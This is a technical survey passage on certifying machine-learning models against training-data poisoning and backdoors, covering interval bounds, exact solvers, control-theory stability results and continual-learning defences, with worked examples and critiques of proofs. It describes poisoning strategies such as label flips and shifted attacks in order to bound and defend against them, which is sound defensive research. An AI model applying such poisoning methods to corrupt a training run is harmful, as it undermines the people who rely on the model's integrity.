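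The method is also slow, because the problem has three on/off variables per labelled example and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with their number. Sabanayagam and colleagues put the limit at graphs the size of the citation datasets Cora-ML and Citeseer. Their faster, incomplete version often gave the same answer as the exact one. An earlier kernel certificate, in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), covers attackers who change the inputs instead of the labels, but it is also incomplete. One advantage of the kernel approach is that its guarantee doesn't depend on a particular random seed, whereas the certificates from Sosnin's group do.

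The certificate is hard to apply to a model that keeps learning, mainly because it describes training to the minimum on a fixed dataset. That minimum doesn't depend on the order of the examples. A model that takes one step per example never reaches the minimum, and what it learns depends heavily on the order.

In principle, an operator could apply the earlier linear bounds to the network by linearising it at each step. With squared loss, the linearised network's updates follow the least-mean-squares rule with the network's gradient in place of the input, so the same worst-case guarantee holds when η times the squared length of that gradient is at most 1. But a network may have billions of weights, and n clean examples can cover at most n directions in weight space. Clean updates remove none of the drift in the other directions, which a backdoor trigger exploits. A linear learner has the same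 problem when an input feature never appears in clean data, but on a much smaller scale.

### How large a push a nonlinear model can absorb

Some results from control theory cover nonlinear training directly. They treat poisoning, noise and numerical errors alike as a disturbance added to the gradient. Sontag (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the possible causes in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*. The aim is to prove what he calls "graceful degradation", meaning that small disturbances do only small harm. Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability.

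The proofs replace convexity with the condition that, wherever the loss is above its minimum, the gradient has at least a certain size, which depends on how far above the minimum the loss is. Like the invex losses mentioned earlier, such a loss has no local minimum above its lowest value. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this condition gradient descent ends up near the minimum if the disturbances are small enough. The proof also requires the curvature to be at most some number L, the learning rate to be at most 1/L, and the loss to grow without limit towards the edges of the allowed region.

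A bound that holds only for small enough disturbances can fail completely for larger ones. Sontag discusses a one-parameter control problem with loss (1 + k²)/(2k), where the positive parameter k sets how strongly a controller pushes a system back towards zero. The loss is lowest at k = 1 and keeps rising as k grows, but its gradient never exceeds one half. If a steady disturbance of 0.3 pushes k upwards, k settles at about 1.58 and the loss rises only from 1 to 1.11. A steady disturbance of 0.6 always exceeds the gradient, so k and the loss both grow without limit. For least mean squares, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the disturbance, with no such threshold.

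De Oliveira and colleagues study the factored linear network, which is the closest of these cases to a neural network. It fails the gradient condition at a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't. Their solution is to prove that moderate disturbances can't bring the weights there. For a network that should compute f = x, pick any number s between 0 and 2 and start with |a + b| at least s. If the combined size of the pushes on a and b stays below

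s(1 − s²/4)/√2,

then |a + b| never falls below s. The best choice of s is about 1.15, which allows pushes of up to 0.54. The loss then falls until it is at most 0.75 times the squared size of the pushes. With pushes of 0.1, for example, the output for x = 1 ends up within about 0.12 of the correct value.

For two equal weights, the theorem's limit is about 30% below the true threshold. The gradient pulls each weight a back toward 1 with strength a(1 − a²), which is at most 0.385 for weights between 0 and 1. If an attacker pushes each weight down by more than that, or 0.77 in total, both weights pass through zero, and the output falls to zero as they do. If the push stays just above this threshold, the weights settle near −1.15, where the output for x = 1 is about 1.33 instead of 1. A stronger push takes them further. When the push stops, the weights move to −1, where the network computes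 f = x again.

The proof covers a hidden layer of any width, but only one input and one output, and it assumes infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the pushes have a fixed maximum size, whereas the push from a poisoned label grows with the weights. With several inputs and outputs, the network has more points where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum, and de Oliveira and colleagues leave a disturbance limit for that case to future work. Adding a ReLU makes the problem harder still, because the gradient is then zero over whole regions of the weights, as it was for the unit that four examples switched off. A proof would have to keep the model out of all those regions.

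## Bounding every weight a neural network could reach in training

The proofs from control theory need a loss with a particular shape, which most neural networks don't have. Another approach computes a bound for one particular training run instead of deriving a general formula. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every weight and updates both as each batch of examples arrives. These ranges form a box that contains every model a permitted attack could have produced.

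### How the method updates the box

Training begins from known weights, so the box starts with no width. For each batch, the method then goes through four steps:

1. For each example, it finds the lowest and highest gradient each weight could have if the example is clean and the model is anywhere in the box. This range accounts for poison in earlier batches.
2. It repeats the calculation, but now lets the example itself change within the attacker's limits. The amount by which the highest gradient rises is the most that poisoning this example could add.
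3. For each weight, it adds up the highest clean gradients, adds the n largest rises, and divides by the batch size. Here n is the number of examples the attacker may alter in each batch. It finds the lowest average gradient in the same way.
4. The new highest weight is the old highest weight minus the learning rate times the lowest average gradient. The new lowest weight is the old lowest weight minus the learning rate times the highest average gradient.

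If the old box contains every reachable model, so does the new one. By induction the box is sound at every step.

Step 3 chooses the n worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker must use one set of examples for all the weights. Suppose one example affects only the first weight and another affects only the second. An attacker who may alter one example can push only one of the two weights, but the box includes the case where both are pushed.

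Steps 1 and 2 use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lowest and a highest value. The method passes these ranges forward through the layers to bound the output, then passes the error backward to bound the gradients. For the factored network f = abx, suppose a and b are both between 0.9 and 1.1, and the training example has x = 1 and y = 1. The output lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so the error lies between −0.19 and 0.21. The gradient for a is the error times b, which interval arithmetic places between −0.209 and 0.231. The upper end is exact, but the true minimum is −0.171. The lower end is too low because the calculation uses b = 0.9 to find the error and then multiplies it by b = 1.1.

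This excess builds up from layer to layer, and Sosnin and colleagues note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. ReLUs add to the excess because, when a unit's input could be either positive or negative, the method has to allow for both the unit learning from the batch and the unit being switched off.

Sosnin and colleagues also adapted a technique called CROWN for the forward pass. CROWN bounds the output by linear functions of the input, which keeps some of the information that plain intervals lose between layers. It gave narrower boxes for deeper networks, but plain intervals could do better for shallow, wide ones, so the method computes both and keeps the tighter result. It always uses intervals for the backward pass.

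After training, the operator runs an input through the network with the final box in place of the weights. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction. To rule out a backdoor, the operator must also replace the input with a range wide enough to include the possible triggers. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that every model in the box classifies correctly. Different models in the box may misclassify different inputs, so certified accuracy can be lower than the accuracy of any one of them.

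### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a model f = wx starts at w = 1 and trains on batches of 10 examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. In every batch, an attacker can change one label by up to 1.

The average label is then between 0.9 and 1.1. Each update moves the weight a tenth of the way toward that average, so the weight stays within 0.1 of the correct value forever.

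The box does much worse. Let h be its half-width, so that the weight lies between 1 − h and 1 + h. Each clean gradient is w − 1, which lies between −h and h, and the altered label can shift the average gradient by 0.1. The lowest average gradient is therefore −h − 0.1, and step 4 gives

new highest weight = 1 + h + 0.1 × (h + 0.1) = 1 + 1.1h + 0.01.

The half-width grows by 10% per step, plus 0.01. After t steps it is 0.1 × (1.1ᵗ − 1).

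| Steps | Furthest the weight can really be from 1 | Half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 25 | 0.093 | 0.983 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1,378 |

The calculation goes wrong by pairing the highest weight with a gradient that only the lowest weight can have. A model at 1 + h has an average gradient of at least h − 0.1, which pulls it back towards 1, so its next value can be at most 1 + 0.9h + 0.01. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so it calculates 10% growth where there is a 10% contraction.

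For this model, the operator could fix the problem by rewriting the update as 0.9w + 0.1 × (average label), where the weight appears only once. There is no general way to do this for a network with many layers.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *MIBP-Cert* that boxes of this kind can only grow. Step 4 adds the learning rate times the width of the gradient range to the old width, and the added amount is never negative. The box keeps growing even after the poisoning stops. If the attacker in the example stops after 10 steps, 40 clean steps reduce the real drift from at most 0.065 to at most 0.001, while the half-width of the box rises from 0.159 to 7.2. Lorenz had already worked on *FullCert* (2024), an interval method that covers attacks on the training data and on test inputs together, and found that the growing bounds often made training diverge.

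Larger batches dilute each poisoned example, but they delay the growth of the half-width only a little because that growth is exponential. When each batch has one altered label, the half-width passes 1 after 26 steps for batches of 10 examples and after 97 steps for batches of 10,000.

### Why arbitrary examples require clipping

So far the attacker could change a label only by a fixed amount. If the attacker can submit anything, a single example can have a gradient of any size, and the box becomes infinitely wide after one step, so the operator has to limit each example's influence during training. Sosnin and colleagues do this by clipping each example's gradient, replacing any entry outside the range from −κ to κ with the nearest end of that range. Clipping the gradient's overall length is more common, but clipping each entry suits interval arithmetic better.

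If an attacker can replace n examples, they get the highest average gradient by removing the n examples with the smallest gradients and adding n examples with gradient κ, the clipping threshold. The resulting certificate applies only to a model trained with this clipping.

In the one-weight example, suppose the attacker can replace one example per batch with anything and the operator clips gradients at κ = 1. The real weight stays within about 0.11 of 1, but the half-width of the box grows by about 9% per step until it passes 1, after 27 steps. From then on, clipping also limits the clean gradients, so the growth changes from exponential to linear, at 0.1 per step. The half-width reaches about 3.3 after 50 steps and 98 after 1,000. But the operator already knew that a clipped update can't move the weight by more than 0.1, so by this stage the box adds almost no information.

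### What the method certified in experiments

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The step counts below are estimated from each dataset's size, the number of passes over it and the batch size.

| Task | Batch size | Training steps | Time per step without bounds | Time per step with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | 10,000 | about 205 | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
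| Retinal scans | 6,000 | about 32 | 0.10 s | 0.96 s |
| Steering angles | 10,000 | about 6 | 42 s | 53 s |

Sosnin and colleagues say their method typically less than doubles training time. That is roughly true for three of the tasks, but the retinal network took nearly ten times as long. Even then, the method is fast enough to run during training. The short training runs are a bigger limitation than the added time. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual, and the worked example shows why.

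The power-use task was a regression on about two million records, mostly using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The certified error grew with the number of examples the attacker could alter, the size of those changes, the size of the network and the learning rate. It shrank with larger batches. Even when the attacker could make bounded changes to every example, the certificate gave useful limits on the error.

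Sosnin and colleagues also attacked this model, altering 2,000 examples per batch to push selected weights in chosen directions. The attacked runs stayed close to the clean one, while the boxes covered a wider area. These attacks chose their examples at random, so a better attack might have moved the weights further.

The retinal-scan experiment is closer to a decision an operator might face. The network had learned to separate normal from abnormal scans without seeing the rarest abnormal class, drusen (deposits under the retina). Sosnin and colleagues then added drusen scans, which an attacker might have poisoned, and continued training only the dense part of the network, using batches of 6,000 scans that were half drusen. When the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the model had before the extra training.

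With fewer than 600 wrong labels per batch, the operator can be sure that the model has gained accuracy on the test scans. Above that number, the extra training may still have helped, but the certificate can't show it. For altered images with correct labels, the certified gain disappeared at about 500 scans with changes of 0.02 per pixel.

The guarantees against backdoors were much weaker. Even without any poisoned training data, a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50%.

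On this task, Sosnin and colleagues report that raising the clipping parameter κ increased certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy. This seems to conflict with their formula, in which a larger κ gives each arbitrary example more influence, so they may have reversed the direction by mistake.

The steering-angle experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts how far to turn the wheel from a camera image. The network first learned from five driving videos. Its dense layers then continued training on a sixth video, which had difficult lighting and labels the attacker could alter. This extra training improved predictions on the new video. The certified error rose with the number of altered labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each label could move.

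Sosnin and colleagues tested Abstract Gradient Training on MNIST against an attacker who could only flip labels. The researchers found no setting in which its guarantees beat those from model voting, which trains many models on separate parts of the data. It beat randomised smoothing only for small numbers of flips. Voting used 3,000 models and needed about 20 hours of training, whereas Abstract Gradient Training took seconds. It also certifies an ordinary training procedure without replacing it.

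MNIST is an unfavourable test for interval bounds, because they are especially loose for the loss that developers normally use with more than two classes. Still, the result is a reason not to use the method as a defence when the operator can change how the model trains.

### Solving each step exactly

MIBP-Cert, by Lorenz and colleagues, removes the looseness in the bounds within each training step by describing the batch, the forward and backward passes and the update as one optimisation problem. A solver finds the lowest and highest value each weight can reach. The method reduces the result to a box, with a separate range for each weight, only at the end of the step, and the next step starts from that box.

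In one of their examples, the solver bounds a small network's output more tightly than interval arithmetic does. The network has two inputs, both between 0 and 2. One ReLU receives their sum and another receives the first input minus the second. The output is the second ReLU's value minus the first's. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. But the difference between two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, so the output can't be positive, and the solver finds the correct range of −4 to 0.

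In the one-weight example, bounding each step exactly recovers the contraction: the half-width goes from h to 0.9h + 0.01 and never exceeds 0.1. Lorenz and colleagues write that their method avoids the divergence of interval bounds, but this can't be true of every model, because representing the weights as a box between steps still discards how they vary together.

Linear regression with three correlated inputs shows the problem. Suppose that in every batch each input has an average square of 1, and each pair of inputs has an average product of 0.6. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the error in the first weight changes by

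new error₁ = 0.9 error₁ − 0.06 error₂ − 0.06 error₃ + the attacker's push.

Real updates shrink any drift by at least 4% per step. But a box allows error₁ to be at its highest while the other two errors are at their lowest, so each step multiplies its half-width h by 0.9 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 1.02. The box therefore grows by 2% per step and diverges, even though each calculation is exact. Solving five steps together would fix this case, because over five steps the real contraction outweighs the looseness the box adds.

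The solver must also solve two optimisation problems per weight at every step. The small power-use network has about 650 weights, so each step would involve about 1,300 problems, each containing the whole batch.

The approach lets an operator set more detailed limits on the attacker, such as allowing it only to raise a certain feature or only to alter examples of one class. The operator can also include features that are categories instead of numbers. Lorenz and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, especially when the attacker can make large changes.

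### Solving the whole run

Sosnin and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of bounding the same short training run. The model was a linear classifier with 10 weights, trained for 14 steps on 128 points from Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. The attacker could flip one label. The table shows the width of the final box, summed over all the weights.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Run time |
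|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact solver | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact solver | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact solver | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The linear relaxation simplifies the problem in much the same way as Bose and colleagues' certificate.

Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the excess width. The rest comes from information the box discards between steps, including how the weights vary together and whether the attacker has already used the one flip. Solving in short windows therefore allows the attacker a new flip in each one. Solving five steps at a time also took far longer than solving all 14 at once, possibly because the loose box at the start of each window made the problems harder.

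A single flip among 128 labels allows only 128 attacks, so Sosnin and colleagues could retrain the model for each one. For every weight, some flip reached each end of the solver's range, which confirms that the ranges were exact. The certified predictions still fell slightly short of the truth, because the box formed by these ranges contains combinations of weights that no flip can produce. Retraining is simpler for an attack this small, but a solver becomes useful when there are too many possible attacks to try.

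The complete method from 2026 includes the test predictions in the same problem as training, so it doesn't need a box around the final weights. But Sosnin and colleagues could prove its answers exact only when fewer than six labels were flipped, using a linear model and 100 points from the Halfmoons dataset.

That isn't far beyond what retraining alone can do. There are about 4 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and Sosnin and colleagues can check them all by retraining many small models at once on a graphics processor. Allowing a fifth flip adds 75 million more, and a sixth adds another 1.2 billion.

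The solver has a clearer advantage when the attacker can change values by any amount within a range, because there are then infinitely many possible attacks. In one experiment, the model predicted diabetes progression from 320 patient records, and the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The solver found an attack that made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

Existing theory suggests that exact bounds for larger models will remain infeasible to compute. Lorenz and colleagues cite a proof that computing exact bounds on the final model belongs to a class of problems generally believed to be harder than the NP-complete ones that solvers already struggle with. Hidden layers need extra on/off variables, and the whole-run problem also contains a separate copy of the weights for each step. The exact formulas cover squared error and hinge loss, but not cross-entropy, which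 most neural network classifiers use.

### What carries over to an endless stream

The interval method's attack budget also suits a model that keeps learning. It allows n poisoned examples in every batch, so it covers an attacker who controls a constant share of the data, as long as no batch contains more than n. If the attacker can't choose when poisoned examples arrive, the number per batch varies by chance. With a 1% share and batches of 10,000, the average is 100, and about one batch in a million contains more than 150. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using probabilities like these to get less conservative guarantees, but a stream that never ends will eventually contain even a one-in-a-million batch.

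The proofs assume a fixed starting point and order of examples, but an operator can still certify the current model, because they know the starting weights and can update the box of reachable weights as data arrive. This works even if the operator has only the poisoned stream. If the received data differ from the clean data in at most n examples per batch, each by a limited amount, then the clean data are also a permitted alteration of the received data. The box around the received run therefore contains the model that the clean data would have produced. If a prediction is the same throughout the box, poisoning didn't change it. The box doesn't cover the effects of batches that haven't arrived yet.

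Inserted examples are harder to handle than altered ones. Sosnin and colleagues assume that each poisoned example replaces a clean one. If an attacker instead inserts an example into a stream that the operator cuts into equal batches, every later example moves back one place, so each later batch gains an example from the batch before it and loses its own last example. A single insertion therefore uses up one of the n permitted replacements in that batch and every later one.

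A more serious problem arises when the model influences its own training data. The proofs assume that examples the attacker doesn't touch are the same in the clean and poisoned runs. But Cursor's models, for example, learn from whether users accept their suggestions. If poison changes a suggestion, honest users' feedback changes too. The attack budget would have to cover all of those changes, which might affect nearly every example over a long run.

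Even without these complications, the interval method's box never shrinks. Weight decay can stop its growth, but, as with expansive updates, it also changes what the model learns. In the one-weight example, decay strong enough to stop the growth makes the model learn a weight below 0.5 instead of 1. The other option is to return regularly to saved weights that the operator trusts, which resets the width to zero. To keep the half-width below 1 in that example, the operator would have to do this every 25 steps and discard whatever the model had learned since the last reset.

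## Learning a sequence of tasks when some are poisoned

Adding a penalty that grows with the distance the weights move is a milder way to limit drift than restoring saved weights. Researchers in continual learning, which means training on a sequence of tasks without full access to the earlier data, adopted such penalties for a reason unrelated to attackers.

### Forgetting and the penalty on change

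When a network learns one task and then another, it often loses the first. Training on the new task changes weights that the old task needs, and nothing in the new data pulls them back. This is catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a regulariser to the loss:

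new weights = the values that minimise loss on the new task + ½ × sum over all weights of Hᵢ × (change in weight i)².

Each Hᵢ acts like the stiffness of a spring that ties weight i to its old value. EWC uses a larger Hᵢ for weights that matter more to the old tasks, as measured by the curvature of the old loss with respect to each weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with each task shuffling the pixels in its own fixed way. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Equal springs on every weight preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC preserved the first and still learned the second. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC forgot much less than plain training but learned new tasks slightly less well. It is less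 clear that the springs need to be unequal, because *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites several experiments in which equal springs did about as well.

If each task supplies a single label for a single weight, the penalised update is

new weight = (label + H × old weight)/(1 + H).

This is the running average again, with η = 1/(1 + H). If the penalty H is 9, the weight moves a tenth of the way to each new label.

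Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, worked out the best penalties for linear regression when nobody attacks and all tasks have the same true weights. In the one-weight model, the best penalty rises by 1 with every task, so the hundredth label moves the weight only about a hundredth of the way toward that label. The weight is then nearly a plain average of all the labels, as in the full-memory anomaly detector, although the learner stores no old examples. Zhao and colleagues prove that this learner's error is as low as if it had pooled the data from every task.

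When the model has many weights, the best penalty in each direction grows with the amount of data the earlier tasks supplied about that direction. The formula assumes that the tasks' covariance matrices commute, meaning that their inputs vary along the same axes and differ only in how much they vary along each one. In a simulation of 20 tasks that broke this assumption, the learner's error still fell to about the same level as the pooled learner's.

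### A game between attacker and defender

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, adds an attacker to this setting. Before each task, the defender chooses the penalties. The attacker knows the current model and the new task's data, and may alter that data as long as the total squared change is at most M on average. The attacker tries to maximise the excess risk, while the defender tries to minimise it without knowing which tasks are poisoned. Excess risk is the model's loss on clean data from all the tasks so far minus the lowest loss any model could achieve.

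Neither side can compute this objective because neither still has the earlier data. Hu and Duan approximate it using the curvature of each task's loss. The approximation is exact for squared error on the observed data. For neural networks, they argue that the leftover terms should be small because overparameterised networks stay close to the linearised regime.

They classify attacks in three ways:

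- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T. It is infrequent if K stays fixed however long the sequence runs.
- An attack is unbounded if the budget M grows at least as fast as T. Otherwise it is bounded.
- An attack is shifted if the changes have a non-zero average, given everything known when the attacker makes them. Raising every label by 1 is a shifted attack. Raising or lowering each label by 1 on the toss of a coin is not.

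| Poisoned tasks | Size of change | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the error falls to zero |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee that the error falls to zero |
| Infrequent | Any | Yes or no | Error falls to zero with a check between tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Error falls to zero, faster with a robust penalty |

### Why frequent attacks defeat the penalty

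The two negative results make up Theorem 3.1. For shifted attacks, the proof uses the one-weight model and an attacker who raises every label by Δ. Whatever penalties the defender chooses, the final weight is a mixture. A fraction r comes from the starting weight and the rest from the labels, so the average error is

r × starting error + (1 − r) × Δ.

Suppose the starting error is 10 and Δ is 1. If the defender's penalties give r = 0.01, the error is 0.1 without an attack and 1.09 with one. Stronger penalties that give r = 0.9 block nearly all of the attack, but the error is 9 even on clean data. To remove the starting error completely, the defender has to let r fall to zero, and the error under attack then settles at Δ.

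Choosing the penalties more carefully doesn't help, because poisoned labels from a true weight of 0 look exactly like honest labels from a true weight of 1. A learner that adapts to the honest labels must also adapt to the poisoned ones and get the weight wrong.

For unshifted attacks, the proof relies on adding enough noise to hide the signal. Averaging T labels divides the variance of their noise by T at best. If the attacker adds random noise with a variance of 10 to every label, the resulting squared error can fall to 0.1 after 100 tasks and 0.001 after 10,000. If the variance of the added noise equals T, the resulting squared error is at least 1 for any T. An operator can prevent this attack by clipping labels to a fixed range, but clipping doesn't stop the shifted attack because Δ can be small.

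Theorem 3.1 in Hu and Duan's paper is weaker than the abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" against these attacks. It states that for some problem instances, no method with this kind of update can be proven to reduce its error to zero. The theorem doesn't rule out success on other problems or show that the harm is large. In the shifted example, an operator who could hold Δ to 0.01 would end up with a model that is wrong by 0.01, which may be acceptable.

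The proof also poisons every task, although an attack on 1% of them would count as frequent too. Poisoning a smaller share does less harm, and learners outside this family can then do much better. For example, if an attacker shifts a random 10% of the labels by Δ, a plain average is off by 0.1Δ, which grows without limit as Δ grows. If the noise is normal, a learner that stored every label and took the median would be off by at most about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise, however large Δ is.

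### Checking each task against the one before

If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the defender can try to find and reject them. In the penalised update, rejecting a task is equivalent to setting an infinite penalty, so the weights don't move.

A large change in the weights can be a sign of poisoning, but it can also occur when honest data corrects a corrupted model. Suppose the true weight is 0 and η is 0.1. A healthy model at 0 moves by 0.5 when it receives a poisoned label of 5, and a corrupted model at 5 moves by the same amount when it receives an honest label of 0. A defender who rejected every large change would block the honest data that could repair the model.

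Hu and Duan's check, which they call task-to-task verification, combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels. In the one-weight model, their score works out to

score = |latest label − previous label|.

The score doesn't depend on the model's starting point, so earlier corruption can't change it. When the model has many weights, the tasks also differ in their inputs, and the score compares the weights implied by each task's data in the directions that both tasks cover.

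The defender can't tell from a high score which of the two tasks is poisoned, so they discard both and go back to the model from two steps earlier. Each detected attack removes about one clean task along with the poisoned one, which is acceptable only if attacks are rare. If every second task were poisoned, this rule could discard the whole sequence.

Theorem 4.4 bounds the error that remains, under these assumptions:

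- The model is linear, the loss is squared error, and all tasks have the same true weights.
- The attacker changes only the labels.
- The defender knows the noise variance σ² and uses Zhao and colleagues' penalties.
- A constant share of the tasks carries information about every direction in weight space.

The defender sets the threshold high enough that, with probability 1 − p, no pair of clean tasks ever triggers it. Attacks that stay below the threshold get through, but each has a limited effect. In the one-weight model, the K poisoned tasks add at most

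K²σ²/(pT)

to the squared error.

With ten poisoned tasks and p = 5%, this bound is 20 times the noise variance after 100 tasks, 0.2 times after 10,000 and 0.002 times after a million. It is therefore weak for short sequences, and it grows with the total number of tasks T if the number of poisoned tasks K is a fixed share of T.

Part of the reason is that the threshold is very high. For 100 tasks and p = 5%, the check rejects two labels only if they differ by about 63 standard deviations of the noise. The threshold is this high because it allows for noise of any distribution. Hu and Duan also derive a tighter threshold for noise without heavy tails, and about 5 standard deviations would be enough for normal noise.

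The proof also seems to have a gap, because it calculates how much a poisoned task adds to the next score without allowing for the next task being poisoned too. Suppose the attacker raises the labels of the first ten tasks by the same amount Δ. Neighbouring labels agree apart from noise, so the check accepts them all. Task 11 is clean and triggers the check, and the defender returns to the model from task 9, which was trained only on poisoned tasks. After 100 tasks, 9 of the 98 accepted labels are poisoned, and the weight is off by about 0.09Δ. Because Δ can be any size, no bound that depends only on K, T, p and σ² can hold for this attack. The theorem therefore appears to hold only when poisoned tasks are isolated from each other.

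A genuine change in the data looks the same as the start of such a run. The general formula for the score includes the difference between the best weights for the two tasks, so the check may also reject clean data when that data changes abruptly.

### Spreading the sensitivity

When every task may be poisoned but the changes are bounded and average out to zero, rejecting tasks does not help. Zhao and colleagues' penalties already bring the error to zero in this case, because averaging removes the added noise. Hu and Duan look for penalties that do so faster.

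An attacker's noise does most damage in directions that the data barely cover, where a small change in the labels implies a large change in the weights. Write g for the amount of data a task supplies about a direction, measured as the sum of squared inputs along it, and s for the fraction of the way the update moves towards the weights that fit the new task. Noise of variance M then adds

M × s²/g

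to the squared error. For given penalties, the attacker's best choice is to spend the whole budget on the direction where s²/g is largest. The robust penalties reduce s in the most exposed directions until their values of s²/g are equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one of them over another. In the remaining directions, the update is the same as before.

In an example with two directions, g is 100 in the first, which is well covered, and 1 in the second. The squared error starts at 1 in each direction, ordinary noise has variance 1 and the attack budget is 10. The standard penalties move the model 99% of the way in the first direction and 50% in the second. The attacker targets the second direction, and the total squared error rises from 2 to 3.01. The robust penalties reduce the moves to 97% and 10%, and the total error under attack is 0.93. Without an attack, the total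 error is 0.83 with the robust penalties and 0.51 with the standard ones.

If the attacker keeps poisoning the poorly covered direction, the total squared error develops as follows:

| Tasks | Standard penalties | Robust penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0110 | 0.0109 |

The advantage is large at first but disappears after many tasks, because by then no method can do better than averaging equally noisy readings of one direction, and the standard penalties already do that.

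The robust penalties are best seen as protection for the early part of a sequence. Theorem 5.3 gives them a lower long-run error than the standard penalties by a constant factor, with both errors shrinking in proportion to 1/T, but it covers only the special case in which the same directions stay protected forever and their shares of the remaining error settle to fixed values. In the two-direction example, equal shares would give an error of about 0.4/T, but the attack on the weaker direction alone keeps the error near 11/T. The shares can't stay equal because the well-covered direction recovers faster, leaving almost all the remaining error in the weaker one. Hu and Duan's test on synthetic data, in which the robust penalties beat the standard ones, used a sequence of only 10 tasks.

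The closed-form penalties require commuting task matrices, as Zhao and colleagues' formula does. Without that assumption, the defender must solve an optimisation problem at every task. In both cases the defender needs to know the attack budget and the noise variance. The assumption that the attack averages out to zero is harder to justify, because an attacker who can add noise to every task could also add a shift, and Theorem 3.1 shows that the shift does more damage.

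### Tests on image classifiers

Hu and Duan tested both defences on image data. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and they trained only a new linear layer on top of it. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. For each dataset, they shuffled the 50,000 training images and split them into 100 tasks of 500.

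The attacker first poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, with a shifted attack. On CIFAR-100, this meant adding 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every image in the task. The check found all ten poisoned tasks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the defended model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while EWC without the check learned more slowly. EWC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained fairly stable under attack, so an operator who watched only accuracy might not have noticed the attack. The network trained from scratch was less stable. Hu and Duan attribute the difference to the frozen pretrained network, which could already extract useful features.

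These experiments differ from the setting of the theorems in several ways:

| | Theorem on task-to-task checking | Tests of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear regression | Linear classifier on frozen features, or a small network |
| What the attacker changes | Labels | Input features, on CIFAR-100 |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Threshold | Derived from the noise variance | 2.5 times the average of the last five scores |
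| After detection | Back two steps | Back one step |

The results are therefore evidence that this kind of check can work outside the theorem's assumptions, but they don't confirm the K²/T bound or extend it to neural networks.

The tests also favoured the check. Random slices of one dataset all come from the same distribution, so there was no legitimate change in the data for the check to mistake for an attack. The poisoned tasks were mostly isolated, since choosing 10 tasks out of 100 at random gives only about one neighbouring pair on average. The CIFAR-100 attack was also very large. It moved each image's list of features by a distance of about 277, and a simple limit on the range of the features might have caught it too.

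An attacker may need to poison fewer than ten tasks. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* that an attacker who poisons a single task is a simpler and more realistic threat.

### Replay against rare and frequent poisoning

Hu and Duan also compared EWC with replay, which mixes stored earlier examples into the new training data. For replay, they used a version of iCaRL with no penalty on changes to the weights. It stored 5 images per class for CIFAR-100 (500 in total) and 10 per class for CIFAR-10 (100 in total).

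Under the rare shifted attacks, replay did better than EWC on both datasets. Their explanation is that the attacker poisons only the current task, so the stored clean examples limit how far the poison moves the model. This fits the CIFAR-100 setup, where 500 images are stored and 500 are new, so about half of the training data stays clean even during an attack. EWC penalizes weight changes in some directions more than others, but it has no stored clean examples to counteract the poison. Replay still learned more slowly than the model with the task-to-task check.

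The frequent attack reversed this order. Replay did much worse than EWC, and the robust penalties did better than both. In this attack, tested only on CIFAR-100, the attacker could add zero-average noise to every task. The budget per task was 2,000, about 19,000 times smaller than the total squared change in a shifted task. The attacker chose the noise to exploit the features the model was most sensitive to.

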